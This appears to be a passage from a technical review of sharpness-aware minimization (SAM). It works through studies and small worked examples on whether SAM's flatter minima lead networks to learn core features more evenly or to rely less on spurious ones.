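To find out why SAM has this effect, Springer and colleagues built a task in which they could measure each feature directly. Each input has four coordinates. The first two form the easy feature, a point on a straight line, with the two classes on opposite sides of the origin. The last two form the hard feature, a point on one of two interleaved spirals, one for each class. Either feature is enough to predict the label, and tightening the spirals makes the hard feature harder.

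The network processes the two features separately. A small three-layer network receives the line coordinates with the spiral coordinates set to zero and outputs a number $\Phi_e$. The same network then receives the spiral coordinates with the line coordinates set to zero and outputs $\Phi_h$. The last layer has just two weights, and the prediction is the sign of

$$v_e\,\Phi_e(x) + v_h\,\Phi_h(x)$$

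No probe is necessary here. The error for the spiral is simply how often the sign of $\Phi_h$ disagrees with the label.

They also simplified SAM. Their version, LSAM, perturbs only the last layer. It replaces $v$ with

$$\tilde v = v + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_v L}{\|\nabla_v L\|}$$

and leaves the weights $\theta$ of the earlier layers alone. It then computes the gradient at $(\tilde v, \theta)$ and uses it to update every layer, as SAM does.

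SGD and SAM both learned to predict the label perfectly. However, SGD represented the spiral poorly, while LSAM learned both features well. The spiral error was highest for SGD ($\rho = 0$) and fell as the radius $\rho$ increased.

LSAM still generally gave a lower spiral error than SGD when Springer and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the feature labels, added random noise to the coordinates, or set features to zero at random. It also helped across a wide range of batch sizes, although the benefit shrank when batches became very large.

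### How the perturbation changes the gradient

With labels $y_i = \pm1$ and the logistic loss, the gradient of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the earlier layers is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_i = -y_i\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(-y_i(v_e\Phi_e + v_h\Phi_h)\big)}_{\lambda_i}\;\underbrace{\big(v_e\nabla_\theta\Phi_e + v_h\nabla_\theta\Phi_h\big)}_{g_i}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number $\lambda_i$ is the example's weight in the update. It is close to 0 for an example that the network classifies correctly with confidence, and close to 1 for one that it gets badly wrong. The vector $g_i$ is the feature gradient, in which $v_e$ and $v_h$ act as learning rates for the two features. LSAM changes only $v_e$ and $v_h$ in this formula, so its whole influence on the earlier layers comes through these two factors.

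Suppose a batch contains two examples with label $+1$. Example A has features $(\Phi_e, \Phi_h) = (2.4, 0.7)$, so the network has learned it well, mostly through the easy feature. Example B has features $(0.24, 0.07)$, so the network classifies it correctly by only a small margin. Let the last-layer weights be $v = (1, 1)$ and let $\rho = 0.5$. The perturbation raises the loss by lowering both weights, the easy feature's more than the hard one's, which gives $\tilde v = (0.52, 0.86)$.

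| | Before the perturbation | After the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of example A | 0.043 | 0.136 |
| Weight of example B | 0.423 | 0.454 |
| Learning rate of the easy feature | 1 | 0.52 |
| Learning rate of the hard feature | 1 | 0.86 |

The perturbation makes the example weights more even. B counts almost ten times as much as A before it, and only about three times as much afterwards. The network can then learn about the spiral from examples it already gets right using the line. With SGD, such examples soon stop contributing, even if the network has learned nothing about their spiral coordinates.

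SAM also slows the learning of the easy feature relative to the hard one. In the toy task, Springer and colleagues found a stronger effect, with the perturbation lowering $v_e$ and raising $v_h$. It raises $v_h$ when the spiral feature points to the wrong label on the examples that contribute most to the loss.

They also show that, for an exponential loss and a batch of one example, LSAM multiplies the example's weight by $e^{\rho\|\Phi(x)\|}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the example's feature vector. The factor is about 3.5 for example A and 1.13 for example B. Examples that the network has learned well typically have large features, so their weights increase the most. When SAM perturbs all the layers of a linear network, the features of every layer contribute to the factor. ReLU networks are harder to interpret because each layer's contribution depends on the input.

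### Isolating the two effects

These effects might accompany the better features without causing them. Springer and colleagues tested this on the toy task by training with SGD and imposing each effect by hand. To even out the example weights, they replaced $(v_e, v_h)$ with fixed values $(1, v_h^*)$ when computing $\lambda_i$ but not $g_i$. To change the learning rates, they used the fixed values in $g_i$ but not $\lambda_i$. In a third set of runs, they used the fixed values in both.

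Each intervention lowered the spiral error by a similar amount, and together they matched LSAM. In this task, then, the two effects account for all of LSAM's advantage, and SGD can reproduce it without perturbing the weights.

The evidence from real networks is less complete. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the example weights were more even at SAM's perturbed parameters than at the original ones. Springer and colleagues could not check the learning-rate effect on these datasets, because SAM perturbs every layer of a real network and they would have needed to know how each layer represents each feature. They suspect, but have not shown, that SAM inhibits well-learned features at every layer.

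They compare the reweighting of examples to group DRO and Just Train Twice, which give more weight to rare or misclassified examples. The comparison is loose, partly because Waterbirds contains counterexamples and the toy task doesn't. A network that relies on the background misclassifies many waterbirds on land, so under SGD these images have weights near 1 until the network fits them. Making the weights more even reduces the weight of these images relative to all the others, which is the opposite of what group DRO does.

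Another of their measurements suggests the opposite. They used the probes to estimate how strongly each feature supports the correct label in each image. Compared with SGD, SAM gave more weight to images in which the hard feature supported the label poorly, and less weight to images in which the easy feature supported it poorly. In Waterbirds, the hard feature is the background, so the images that gained weight should include waterbirds on land. These are median weights for many small bins of images, so they don't show whether a whole group's share of the gradient rose or fell.

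### Can balance and flatness be separated?

The toy interventions show that SGD can learn the spiral without an objective that rewards flatness. They don't show that the resulting minima are sharp, because balancing features tends to flatten the loss. For the logistic loss, the part of the Hessian that belongs to the last layer is

$$H_v = \frac1n\sum_i \lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)\,\Phi(x_i)\,\Phi(x_i)^\top$$

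The curvature in the direction of a feature grows with the square of that feature's values. Other things being equal, a method that stops the easy feature from growing too large therefore also limits the steepest curvature. The two explanations overlap here, which leaves open whether flatness itself helps or only accompanies balanced features.

*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) approaches this by modifying the training data. Its method, USEFUL, trains a network for a few epochs and splits each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs. It then duplicates the examples in the higher-loss cluster and restarts training from scratch. Most of the duplicated examples lack the features the network learned first. On CIFAR-10, USEFUL duplicated about 30% of the images.

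On CIFAR-10, SGD with USEFUL found a minimum whose largest eigenvalue was clearly smaller than plain SGD's, though not as small as SAM's. USEFUL does not perturb the weights or measure curvature, which suggests that flatter minima can be a consequence of more even feature learning. It also lowered test error on every dataset tested, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it did so by more than duplicating random examples did. Combining it with SAM or ASAM lowered the error further, so neither optimiser removes the imbalance completely.

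Nguyen and colleagues also prove that SAM learns features more evenly than gradient descent. They study a two-layer convolutional network that cubes the output of each filter. Every input contains a weak feature of strength $\beta_d$, and a share $\alpha$ of the inputs also contains a strong feature of strength $\beta_e$. From the same starting point, a feature's early growth is proportional to its frequency times the cube of its strength. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta_e = 1$ and $\beta_d = 0.2$, the strong feature grows about 110 times as fast as the weak one at first.

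Let $G_e$ and $G_d$ measure how well the filters match the strong and the weak feature under gradient descent, and $S_e$ and $S_d$ the same under SAM. The theorem states that, from the same initialisation and for small learning rates and radii,

$$S_e - S_d < G_e - G_d$$

at every step early in training. SAM still learns the strong feature first. Its simplicity bias is weaker than that of gradient descent, but it has one.

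The inequality is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the two methods after the same number of steps. Gradient descent with a smaller learning rate would also have a smaller gap, because it would have learned less overall. In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, SAM was slower. The match with the strong feature rose sharply at around step 250 under gradient descent and around step 450 under SAM. But after about step 500, SAM matched the weak feature better than gradient descent did, while its match with the strong feature was still lower. A delay alone would not produce this, so SAM did change the balance between the features.

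Nguyen and colleagues are mainly interested in test data from the training distribution, where every feature is useful. They describe their result as complementary to that of Springer and colleagues because it concerns how evenly a network learns a fixed set of features. In a brief test on Waterbirds, SAM improved performance on a balanced test set by 6.2% and USEFUL improved it by 5.8%. The similar gains from two such different methods fit the balancing explanation, although this is only one dataset.

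### Minor features first, major features later

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that SAM's effect on a feature changes during training. Moon and colleagues derive how it changes in a simpler model, a two-layer diagonal linear network. This network multiplies each input coordinate $x_j$ by one weight from each layer and adds up the results. The product of the two weights is the coefficient $\beta_j$, which measures how much the network uses coordinate $j$.

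Most of the analysis uses a single training example with label $+1$ and coordinates $0 < \mu_1 < \dots < \mu_d$. Coordinates with large $\mu_j$ are called major features and those with small $\mu_j$ minor features. All the weights start at the same value $\alpha$, so the two layers stay equal throughout training. Here $w_j$ denotes the weight of coordinate $j$ in either layer, and $\beta_j = w_j^2$.

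The gradient with respect to $w_j$ is proportional to $\mu_j w_j$. Over both layers, its length is proportional to

$$n = \sqrt{2\sum_k \mu_k^2 w_k^2}$$

SAM's perturbation therefore lowers $w_j$ by $\rho\,\mu_j w_j/n$, which is a fraction $\rho\mu_j/n$ of the weight. Major features lose a larger fraction than minor ones. Taking the gradient at the perturbed weights gives the growth rate of each coefficient:

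$$\frac{d\beta_j}{dt} = r_j\,\beta_j, \qquad r_j = 2\mu_j\left(1 - \frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{n}\right)$$

Moon and colleagues take the learning rate to be infinitesimally small and rescale time to remove a factor common to all coordinates. With $\rho = 0$, the formula gives gradient descent, under which a feature's growth rate is $2\mu_j$.

The table works this out for two features of strength 1 and 2 with $\rho = 1$.

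| | Growth rate, $\mu = 1$ | Growth rate, $\mu = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, $n = 1.5$ | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| SAM, $n = 2.5$ | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| SAM, $n = 10$ | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Gradient descent | 2 | 4 |

The minor feature grows faster as long as $n$ is below 3, and for very small $n$ the major feature shrinks. As the weights grow, $n$ increases and a perturbation of fixed length becomes small compared with the weights, so SAM behaves almost like gradient descent. In general, the feature whose strength is closest to $n/(2\rho)$ grows fastest, so the fastest growth shifts from minor to major features as $n$ increases.

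What happens over a whole run depends on the initial scale $\alpha$. Moon and colleagues prove that there are three regimes:

- If $\alpha$ is too small, all the coefficients eventually shrink. The network ends up near zero and never learns the task.
- For intermediate $\alpha$, minor features can grow fastest at first, and major ones take over later.
- If $\alpha$ is large, the strongest feature grows fastest from beginning to end.

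For features of strengths 1 and 2 with $\rho = 1$, the last regime starts at $\alpha \approx 0.95$, and the boundary between the other two lies somewhere between 0.32 and 0.60. In a simulation with five features of strength 4 to 8 and $\alpha = 0.4$, each feature in turn had the largest coefficient, from the weakest to the strongest. In the intermediate regime, a weaker feature's coefficient can become more than ten times as large as the strongest feature's.

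But this preference for minor features doesn't last. Moon and colleagues prove that if the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle into fixed proportions, SAM ends up with the same proportions as gradient descent. These proportions give the largest margin for a given sum of absolute coefficients. With a single training example, that means relying on the strongest feature alone. If the background were the major feature in Waterbirds, SAM would only delay the network's reliance on it, and the outcome would depend on when training stopped. In real training, weight decay might preserve the early preference for longer, because it keeps the weights from growing without limit.

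This picture is compatible with the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues that SAM learns the strong feature first when the radius is small. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $n = 2.5$, the growth rates in the table would be 1.92 and 3.68, so the major feature would lead, but by slightly less than under gradient descent.

A linear network trained on a single example is far from practice. Moon and colleagues found the same progression in simulations with 100 random examples, with deeper diagonal networks and with ordinary discrete steps. The progression also appeared with random starting weights, although the exact order of the features varied between runs. The effect requires more than one layer. With one layer and a single training example, SAM follows exactly the same path as gradient descent.

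They also trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, which are white on a black background. They then used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a network's output. It mostly highlighted the digit after training with gradient descent and the background after training with SAM. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, SAM put more emphasis on whichever was darker, the digit or the background.

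So a minor feature here is one with small input values, whether or not it reliably predicts the label. SAM's preference for minor features would help when the spurious feature is the stronger one and do harm when it is the weaker one. The theory is also only loosely connected to the MNIST result. Black pixels have the value 0, and in the linear model a coordinate with $\mu_j = 0$ has a growth rate of zero, so the network would never learn to use it. A convolutional network can still pick up information at background positions, because its filters cover neighbouring pixels and may include part of the digit.

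The analysis concerns SAM and not ASAM, but the same calculation is easy to repeat with ASAM's element-wise perturbation. The growth rate becomes

$$r_j = 2\mu_j\left(1 - \frac{\rho\,\mu_j\beta_j}{\sqrt{2\sum_k \mu_k^2\beta_k^2}}\right)$$

Here ASAM slows the growth of a feature in proportion to $\mu_j\beta_j$, the feature's contribution to the output. Doubling every weight leaves the growth rates unchanged, so the initial scale no longer matters and, in this model, ASAM continues to even out the growth of features as the weights grow. With equal coefficients, $\rho = 1$ and strengths 1 and 2, the rates are 1.37 and 1.47, compared with 2 and 4 under gradient descent. At the more usual radius of 0.5, the rates are 1.68 and 2.74, so the major feature still grows clearly faster.

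### Can features be fewer and more balanced?

An earlier finding seems to contradict the claim that SAM makes features more diverse. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that SAM reduces the rank of a network's features, meaning the number of dimensions they effectively occupy. They measured rank as the number of principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) needed to account for 99% of the variance. The reduction appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and for several kinds of training objective.

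In a two-layer ReLU network, Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the reduction in rank to units that SAM switches off entirely. A single update on one example with the squared loss shows why. The network's output is $\sum_j a_j h_j$, where $h_j$ is the output of ReLU unit $j$. SAM's perturbation changes each $a_j$ in proportion to $h_j$, raising it if the prediction is too high and lowering it if the prediction is too low. In both cases, this adds a term to the update that lowers the input of each active unit, with a larger reduction for units with larger outputs. A unit whose input falls below zero for every training example outputs zero and no longer contributes to the representation.

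This pressure resembles the one that Springer and colleagues describe, since both act most strongly on large activations. The results are compatible because a balanced representation doesn't need many dimensions. A linear probe needs just one direction to separate water from land and another to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The network's other dimensions may hold redundant copies of these features or details of individual training images.

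Suppose the features of an SGD network have ten principal components. The easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance, the hard feature for 2%, and eight other directions for 1% each. It takes nine components to reach 99% of the variance, so the rank is 9. In a SAM network, the easy feature might account for 60%, the hard feature for 39.5%, and everything else for 0.5%. Two components are enough to reach 99%, so the rank is only 2, even though the two features are much more evenly represented.

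A lower rank also doesn't imply a higher probe error, because rank depends on variance. A direction with 0.5% of the variance may not count towards the rank, yet a probe could read a feature from it perfectly if the two classes are well separated along it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the reduction in rank as a side effect of SAM, not the source of its benefits. When they forced a network's features into fewer dimensions directly, it did not generalise better. But the lower rank does limit the sense in which SAM's features can be called diverse. In Springer and colleagues' probe experiments, each dataset has two labelled features that both predict the training label. SAM could improve these two while discarding features unrelated to the label, such as which of two kinds of forest is behind a landbird. A later task that depended on such a feature might then be harder for a SAM network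 than for an SGD one.

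## The view that flatness gives no protection against spurious features

A network can learn several features well and still rely on the wrong one. Sceptics about flatness doubt that the shape of the loss landscape affects which one it uses. They can accept that SAM lowers curvature and raises average accuracy. Their case rests on four claims: the solution that uses the spurious feature may itself be the flat one, the average loss hides how the network performs on small groups, flatness doesn't depend on whether a feature is core or spurious, and sharpness can fall without any improvement in what a network has learned.

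### Flat solutions that use the easy feature

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied which feature a network uses when several predict the label equally well. They built training sets in which the features always vary together. For example, every image with label 1 might show a small red square and every image with label 2 a medium-sized blue ellipse. Colour, shape or size alone then gives perfect training accuracy. To find out which feature a network had used, they tested it on images with all combinations of the features and scored its predictions against each feature. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other features.

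Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a small residual network and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts, on two datasets. One contained simple drawn shapes that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation, and the other contained photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity.

On the drawn shapes, all three architectures relied almost completely on colour. Only the residual network also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On the faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three accounted for all the predictions, so the networks must have used some unlabelled feature as well. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the set of predictive features, the networks used scale instead, and when they removed ethnicity, the networks used gender.

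Networks trained on such data rarely end up using orientation, so Scimeca and colleagues produced orientation networks by training on images with all combinations of the features, labelled by orientation. They did the same for each of the other features. All these networks should also fit the original training set, so they could compare the loss on that set around each network. For residual networks, the loss surface was flat and wide around those that used colour and a narrow valley around those that used orientation. For faces, the surface was only slightly flatter around the ethnicity network than around the age network.

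Solutions that use the preferred features also seem to be more common in weight space. Scimeca and colleagues moved each network's weights by a random amount, retrained it for 50 epochs and checked whether it still used the same feature. Networks that had used colour went back to using it even after large moves, while the others increasingly switched to colour. Scimeca and colleagues also joined pairs of networks by curved paths along which the training loss stayed near zero. On the path from a colour network to an orientation network, the networks kept using colour until close to the orientation end.

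Scimeca and colleagues explain these results by simplicity. They looked for the smallest version of the residual network that could learn each labelling with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks' preferences followed the same order. Earlier theory suggests that simple functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than complex ones do, so training is more likely to find them. If the spurious feature is the simple one, a method that favours flat, wide regions may tend to learn it.

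These experiments show only that flatness and simplicity go together. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, prove that one leads to the other in a special case. They study two-layer networks whose output is the sum of $m$ units, $\sum_j \phi(\theta_j^\top x)$, where $\theta_j$ holds the weights of unit $j$. Among all such networks with zero training loss, those with the lowest Hessian trace satisfy

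$$\theta_j^\top x_i = \phi^{-1}(y_i/m)$$

for every unit $j$ and every training example $i$ with target $y_i$. All the units therefore compute the same linear feature of the training data.

Suppose, for instance, that two units cube their inputs and their outputs must sum to 2 on an example of length 1. The squared gradient of the summed output is 18 if each unit outputs 1, and 22.7 if one outputs 2 and the other outputs 0. The equal split is therefore flatter, and it makes the two units identical.

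The theorem applies to smooth activation functions but not ReLUs, and only when there are at least as many input dimensions as training examples. "One linear feature" means one weighted sum of all the inputs, which could combine the bird and the background. The theorem therefore shows that the flattest network is simple in this sense, but not that it uses only the spurious feature.

There are good replies to this argument. Scimeca and colleagues did not train any networks with SAM, and they compared networks that had learned different labellings. A network that learned orientation may be sharp because orientation is hard to learn, in which case its sharpness is little evidence about the minima available with a single biased training set. Their numerical estimates of curvature also match the networks' feature preferences less closely than their pictures do. On the faces, gender gave the steepest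 surface, although the networks relied on gender more than age. The estimates average over random directions at a fixed distance, so they also depend on the scale of the weights.

Which feature is easiest also depends on the network and the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used digit-and-photograph images like those of Shah and colleagues, but replaced ReLUs with activation functions learned for the purpose. Training moved towards the digit or the photograph depending on the activation function. On Waterbirds, the probes of Springer and colleagues decoded the bird more accurately than the background, so the background, which is the spurious feature, is not clearly the easier one even there. The argument therefore shows that flatness can favour a spurious feature, but it does not show that this usually happens.

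### A small group's sharpness in the average

Because each group counts in proportion to its size, the sharpness that SAM and ASAM minimise hardly reflects the smallest groups. Suppose that the loss has a curvature of 50 in some direction for the 56 waterbirds on land, and a curvature of 1 in the same direction for the other 4,739 training images. The curvature of the average loss is then

$$\frac{56 \times 50 + 4{,}739 \times 1}{4{,}795} \approx 1.57$$

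If SAM reduced the small group's curvature to 1, the average curvature would fall only from 1.57 to 1. The effect on the group itself would be much larger. If its loss surface on new images is shifted by 0.5 from the surface on the training images, its loss rises by 6.25 with a curvature of 50 and by 0.125 with a curvature of 1.

The same dilution applies to the trace of the Hessian, which SAM reduces when it uses batches of one. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, give a formula for how the trace divides among the training examples. For a network $f$ that fits every example exactly under the squared loss,

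$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_w f(x_i)\|^2$$

Each example contributes to the trace according to how strongly its output responds to the weights. If the outputs for all Waterbirds images respond equally strongly, the images of waterbirds on land contribute 1.2% of the trace. If the squared gradients for those images are ten times as large as for the other images, they still contribute only 10.6%.

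Defenders of SAM can point out that it computes each perturbation from a small subset of the training data rather than from the average over the whole set. Foret and colleagues found sharpness on such subsets more informative than sharpness on the full set. A random subset of 32 Waterbirds images has a 31% chance of containing at least one waterbird on land. In the example, the loss on a subset with exactly one such image has a curvature of 2.5 instead of 1.57.

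By itself this changes little, because most subsets contain no such image and the average over subsets is still 1.57. But small subsets also change the direction in which SAM perturbs the weights. Late in training, the common images have gradients close to zero, so a single badly fitted image can determine that direction. Because the perturbation always has length $\rho$, SAM then moves the weights the full distance in the direction in which that image's loss rises fastest. The correction to the weights is still divided by the size of the subset, and the effect fades once the network fits the image. The reply therefore weakens the argument, but SAM still doesn't treat the groups equally.

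### Which feature does a flat minimum use?

Even measuring sharpness perfectly in every group might not help, because sharpness doesn't depend on whether a feature is core or spurious. A two-feature example, which is not a published result, illustrates this.

Let the labels be $y = \pm1$, and let each input have two features, $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 4y$. Both predict the label perfectly, but the second is four times as large. Each passes through a product of two equal weights, so the model is

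$$f(x) = w_1^2\,x_1 + w_2^2\,x_2$$

where each $w_i^2$ stands for two separate weights that happen to have the same value. The contributions of the two features to the output are $c_1 = w_1^2$ and $c_2 = 4w_2^2$. With the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the model fits the data whenever $c_1 + c_2 = 1$.

At such a fit, the Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue, the squared length of the gradient of $f$. Each of the two weights behind feature $i$ adds $x_i^2 w_i^2$ to it, which gives

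$$\lambda = 2w_1^2 + 32w_2^2 = 2c_1 + 8c_2$$

For adaptive sharpness, each entry of the gradient is multiplied by its weight first, and the result is

$$\lambda_{\text{adaptive}} = 2w_1^4 + 32w_2^4 = 2c_1^2 + 2c_2^2$$

The highest rise in loss within a radius $\rho$ is about $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times these numbers, so they serve as the two measures of sharpness.

| Solution | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
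|---|---|---|
| Small feature only | 2 | 2 |
| Large feature only | 8 | 2 |
| Both equally | 5 | 1 |

The flattest solution by the ordinary measure uses only the small feature, while the flattest by the adaptive measure relies on the features equally. The ordinary measure favours the small feature because a small error in a weight matters less when the weight multiplies a small input. Neither formula changes if we swap the names "core" and "spurious".

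If the large feature is spurious, the flattest solution by the ordinary measure ignores it and classifies every new example correctly. If the small feature is spurious, that solution misclassifies every example in which the two features disagree. The flattest solution by the adaptive measure is the same compromise between the features in both cases. When the features disagree, their contributions cancel and the output is exactly zero.

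The preference for the small feature also depends on units. If we rescale the inputs so that both features have size 1, every solution has an ordinary sharpness of 2. Training also does not always end at the flattest solution. Moon and colleagues found that, in networks of the same kind, SAM relies on minor features first and on major ones later, so the features a network relies on depend on the path training takes as well as on the minimum.

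### What exceptions in the training data change

An important limit of the example is that its training data contain no exceptions, whereas Waterbirds has 240. Suppose the large feature is core and the small one spurious, and add a training example with label 1 whose features are $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 4$. A model that fits it must satisfy $c_2 - c_1 = 1$ as well as $c_1 + c_2 = 1$, so $c_2 = 1$ and $c_1 = 0$. This one exception rules out every solution that uses the spurious feature, however flat it was.

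Ordinary training also gives exceptions more influence as it goes on. Under the logistic loss, an image's weight in the gradient is the probability the network gives to the wrong label. A network that relies on the background might give the wrong label a probability of 0.03% on the 4,555 images where bird and background agree, and 90% on the 240 exceptions. The exceptions would then supply more than 99% of the total weight. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that capable networks can overcome simplicity bias in this way, because once they have fully learned the spurious feature, the examples that agree with it stop contributing to the gradient and the few that contradict it dominate.

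However, a network can also fit exceptions by memorising them, and then the argument from the two-feature example returns. Give each exception an extra input of size 4 that is zero in every other example, like a particular twig that appears in only one photograph. This input also has its own pair of equal weights. A model that relies only on the spurious feature outputs −1 on an exception with label 1, so the extra input must contribute 2. With 5% exceptions, as in Waterbirds, the average of the squared gradients, which equals the trace, is as follows:

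| Solution | Ordinary trace | Adaptive trace |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 8 | 2 |
| Spurious feature only, exceptions memorised | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Both features equally, exceptions memorised | 5.4 | 1.1 |

All three solutions have zero training loss, but only the first classifies new exceptions correctly. It is also the sharpest of the three by the ordinary measure. By the adaptive measure, using both features equally is flatter than the first solution, and the flattest solution of all gets 45% of its output from the spurious feature and 55% from the core one. Its output on a new exception has the right sign but a size of only 0.09 instead of 1. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace gives the same result here, since the two are equal for the core solution and the eigenvalue can't exceed the trace for the others.

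Large networks memorise exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network did on Waterbirds. *When Data Imbalance Helps* also cites earlier evidence that a small subset of neurons accounts for a network's fit to atypical examples from minority groups.

The best reply is that SAM may not settle in the flattest solution. In the memorising solution that uses only the spurious feature, the loss on each exception alone has a curvature of 18, compared with 8 in the core solution. A gradient step on one exception can overshoot there if the learning rate is above 0.11, whereas the limit in the core solution is 0.25. Training with small batches may therefore leave the memorising solution even though the average loss is flatter there.

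*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* supports this reply by finding that SAM tolerates shared curvature better than curvature from a few examples. In its experiment with a two-layer ReLU network, the highest curvature of any single example was 94.4 under SGD and 52.3 under SAM with a radius of 0.1. But coherence, which indicates how far the examples share directions of curvature, was also lower under SAM, at 66 compared with 134. The lower coherence fits poorly with the claim that SAM favours solutions whose examples share more of their curvature.

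The theory also predicts that, among solutions with the same trace, SAM is more strongly biased than SGD towards those that use fewer input features. In that setting only two features determine the label, so dropping the others does no harm. On Waterbirds, a network that leaves a memorising solution could start relying on the bird, but it could also keep using the background and misclassify the exceptions.

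### Lower sharpness through overconfidence

Sharpness can also fall because a network becomes more confident, without any change in the features it uses. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found this while investigating why SAM works poorly for language models. ("Spurious" in their title describes a misleading reduction in sharpness, not a spurious feature.)

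The class scores that a classifier passes to the softmax are called logits. The Hessian of the loss has two parts:

$$H = \frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\big)J_i \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k (p_{ik}-y_{ik})\,\nabla_w^2 f_k(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for example $i$, and $J_i$ describes how the example's logits change with the weights. In the second part, $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

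The first part shrinks when the probabilities approach 0 and 1, whether or not the prediction is right. With two classes, its middle factor is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.001 when it gives one class a probability of 99.9%. Singh and colleagues call this the logit path to lower sharpness. The second part shrinks when the predictions become more accurate or when the logits depend on the weights in a simpler way, and they call this the functional path.

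The logit path could be harmful with spurious features. Suppose a network is 99.9% confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird. Its loss on this image is 6.9, ten times that of an undecided network, but the confidence factor in the first part of the Hessian is 250 times smaller. Low curvature in a group's loss may therefore mean that the network makes confident mistakes on that group. The loss is still steep there, and SAM penalises slope too, so it doesn't simply reward confident mistakes.

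Singh and colleagues measured how much each path contributes to the gradient of SAM's sharpness penalty. The two contributions were similar for most of training in vision transformers, but the logit path dominated almost from the start in language models. The contributions also usually pointed in partly opposite directions, so following one path tended to undo progress on the other.

They then changed SAM to favour the functional path. The gradient of the loss combines how the logits respond to the weights with how the loss responds to the logits. SAM computes both at the perturbed weights. Functional-SAM computes only the first there and keeps the second at the original weights:

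$$g = J(w+\hat\delta)^\top\,\nabla_f L(w)$$

A second change, preconditioning, scales the perturbation by the same statistics that AdamW uses to scale its steps. AdamW is the usual optimiser for language models. The table gives results for a 23.9-million-parameter model trained on web text.

| Method | Validation loss | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
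| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM had by far the smallest maximum eigenvalue but also the worst validation loss, even though it computes two gradients per step. Increasing SAM's radius only raised the loss, so the best choice was not to use SAM at all. The differences in loss were small but exceeded the variation between random seeds, which was only in about the fourth decimal place. At 1.2 billion parameters, preconditioned Functional-SAM reached a loss of 2.61 and AdamW 2.63, while ordinary SAM broke down numerically.

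In the same table, the two improved methods also ended at flatter minima than AdamW, and the trace puts the three sharpness-aware methods in the right order, so the problem may be a poor measure of flatness rather than flatness itself. It is also unclear how far these results apply to the spurious-feature benchmarks. Waterbirds and CelebA are image datasets, and the logit path didn't dominate in vision. CivilComments and MultiNLI are text datasets, but researchers usually fine-tune an existing model on them, and Singh and colleagues mention fine-tuning as the main exception to SAM's poor record on language. Their validation text came from the training distribution, so they did not test whether the functional path reduces reliance on a spurious feature.

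### Equally flat networks that do and don't generalise

Wen, Li and Ma show that two networks can be equally flat and fit the training data equally well, even though one is always right on new data and the other is almost always wrong. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers that are either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The other $d-2$ numbers do not affect the label.

In a two-layer ReLU network with biases, one solution uses four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, and classifies every possible input correctly. Another solution memorises the training set. It has a separate unit for each training example, with weights that point towards the example and a bias so negative that the unit outputs zero on every other input. The network therefore outputs zero on any new input, which counts as an error. With $n$ training examples, its error rate is $1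 - n/2^d$, which is 99.99999% for $n = 100$ and $d = 30$.

Both networks are as flat as a network that fits the data can be. For an input $x$ with label ±1, the squared gradient of the output is at least $2\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}$. Here $\|x\|^2 = d$, so the bound is $2\sqrt{d+1}$, or 11.1 for $d = 30$. Both networks reach this bound on every training example, so both have a trace of 22.3, and no method could choose between them by sharpness alone.

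Wen and colleagues tested this theory on four versions of the network, with $n = 100$ and $d = 30$. They trained with SAM on batches of one, because this lowers the trace.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
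| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The "yes" answers in the middle column depend on conditions on the training set. Without biases, for example, the number of training examples must grow slightly faster than $d$. With biases, SAM found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data, and its accuracy began to fall after 4,000 epochs. So minimising sharpness can make performance on new data worse, and whether it does may depend on a detail such as whether the model has biases.

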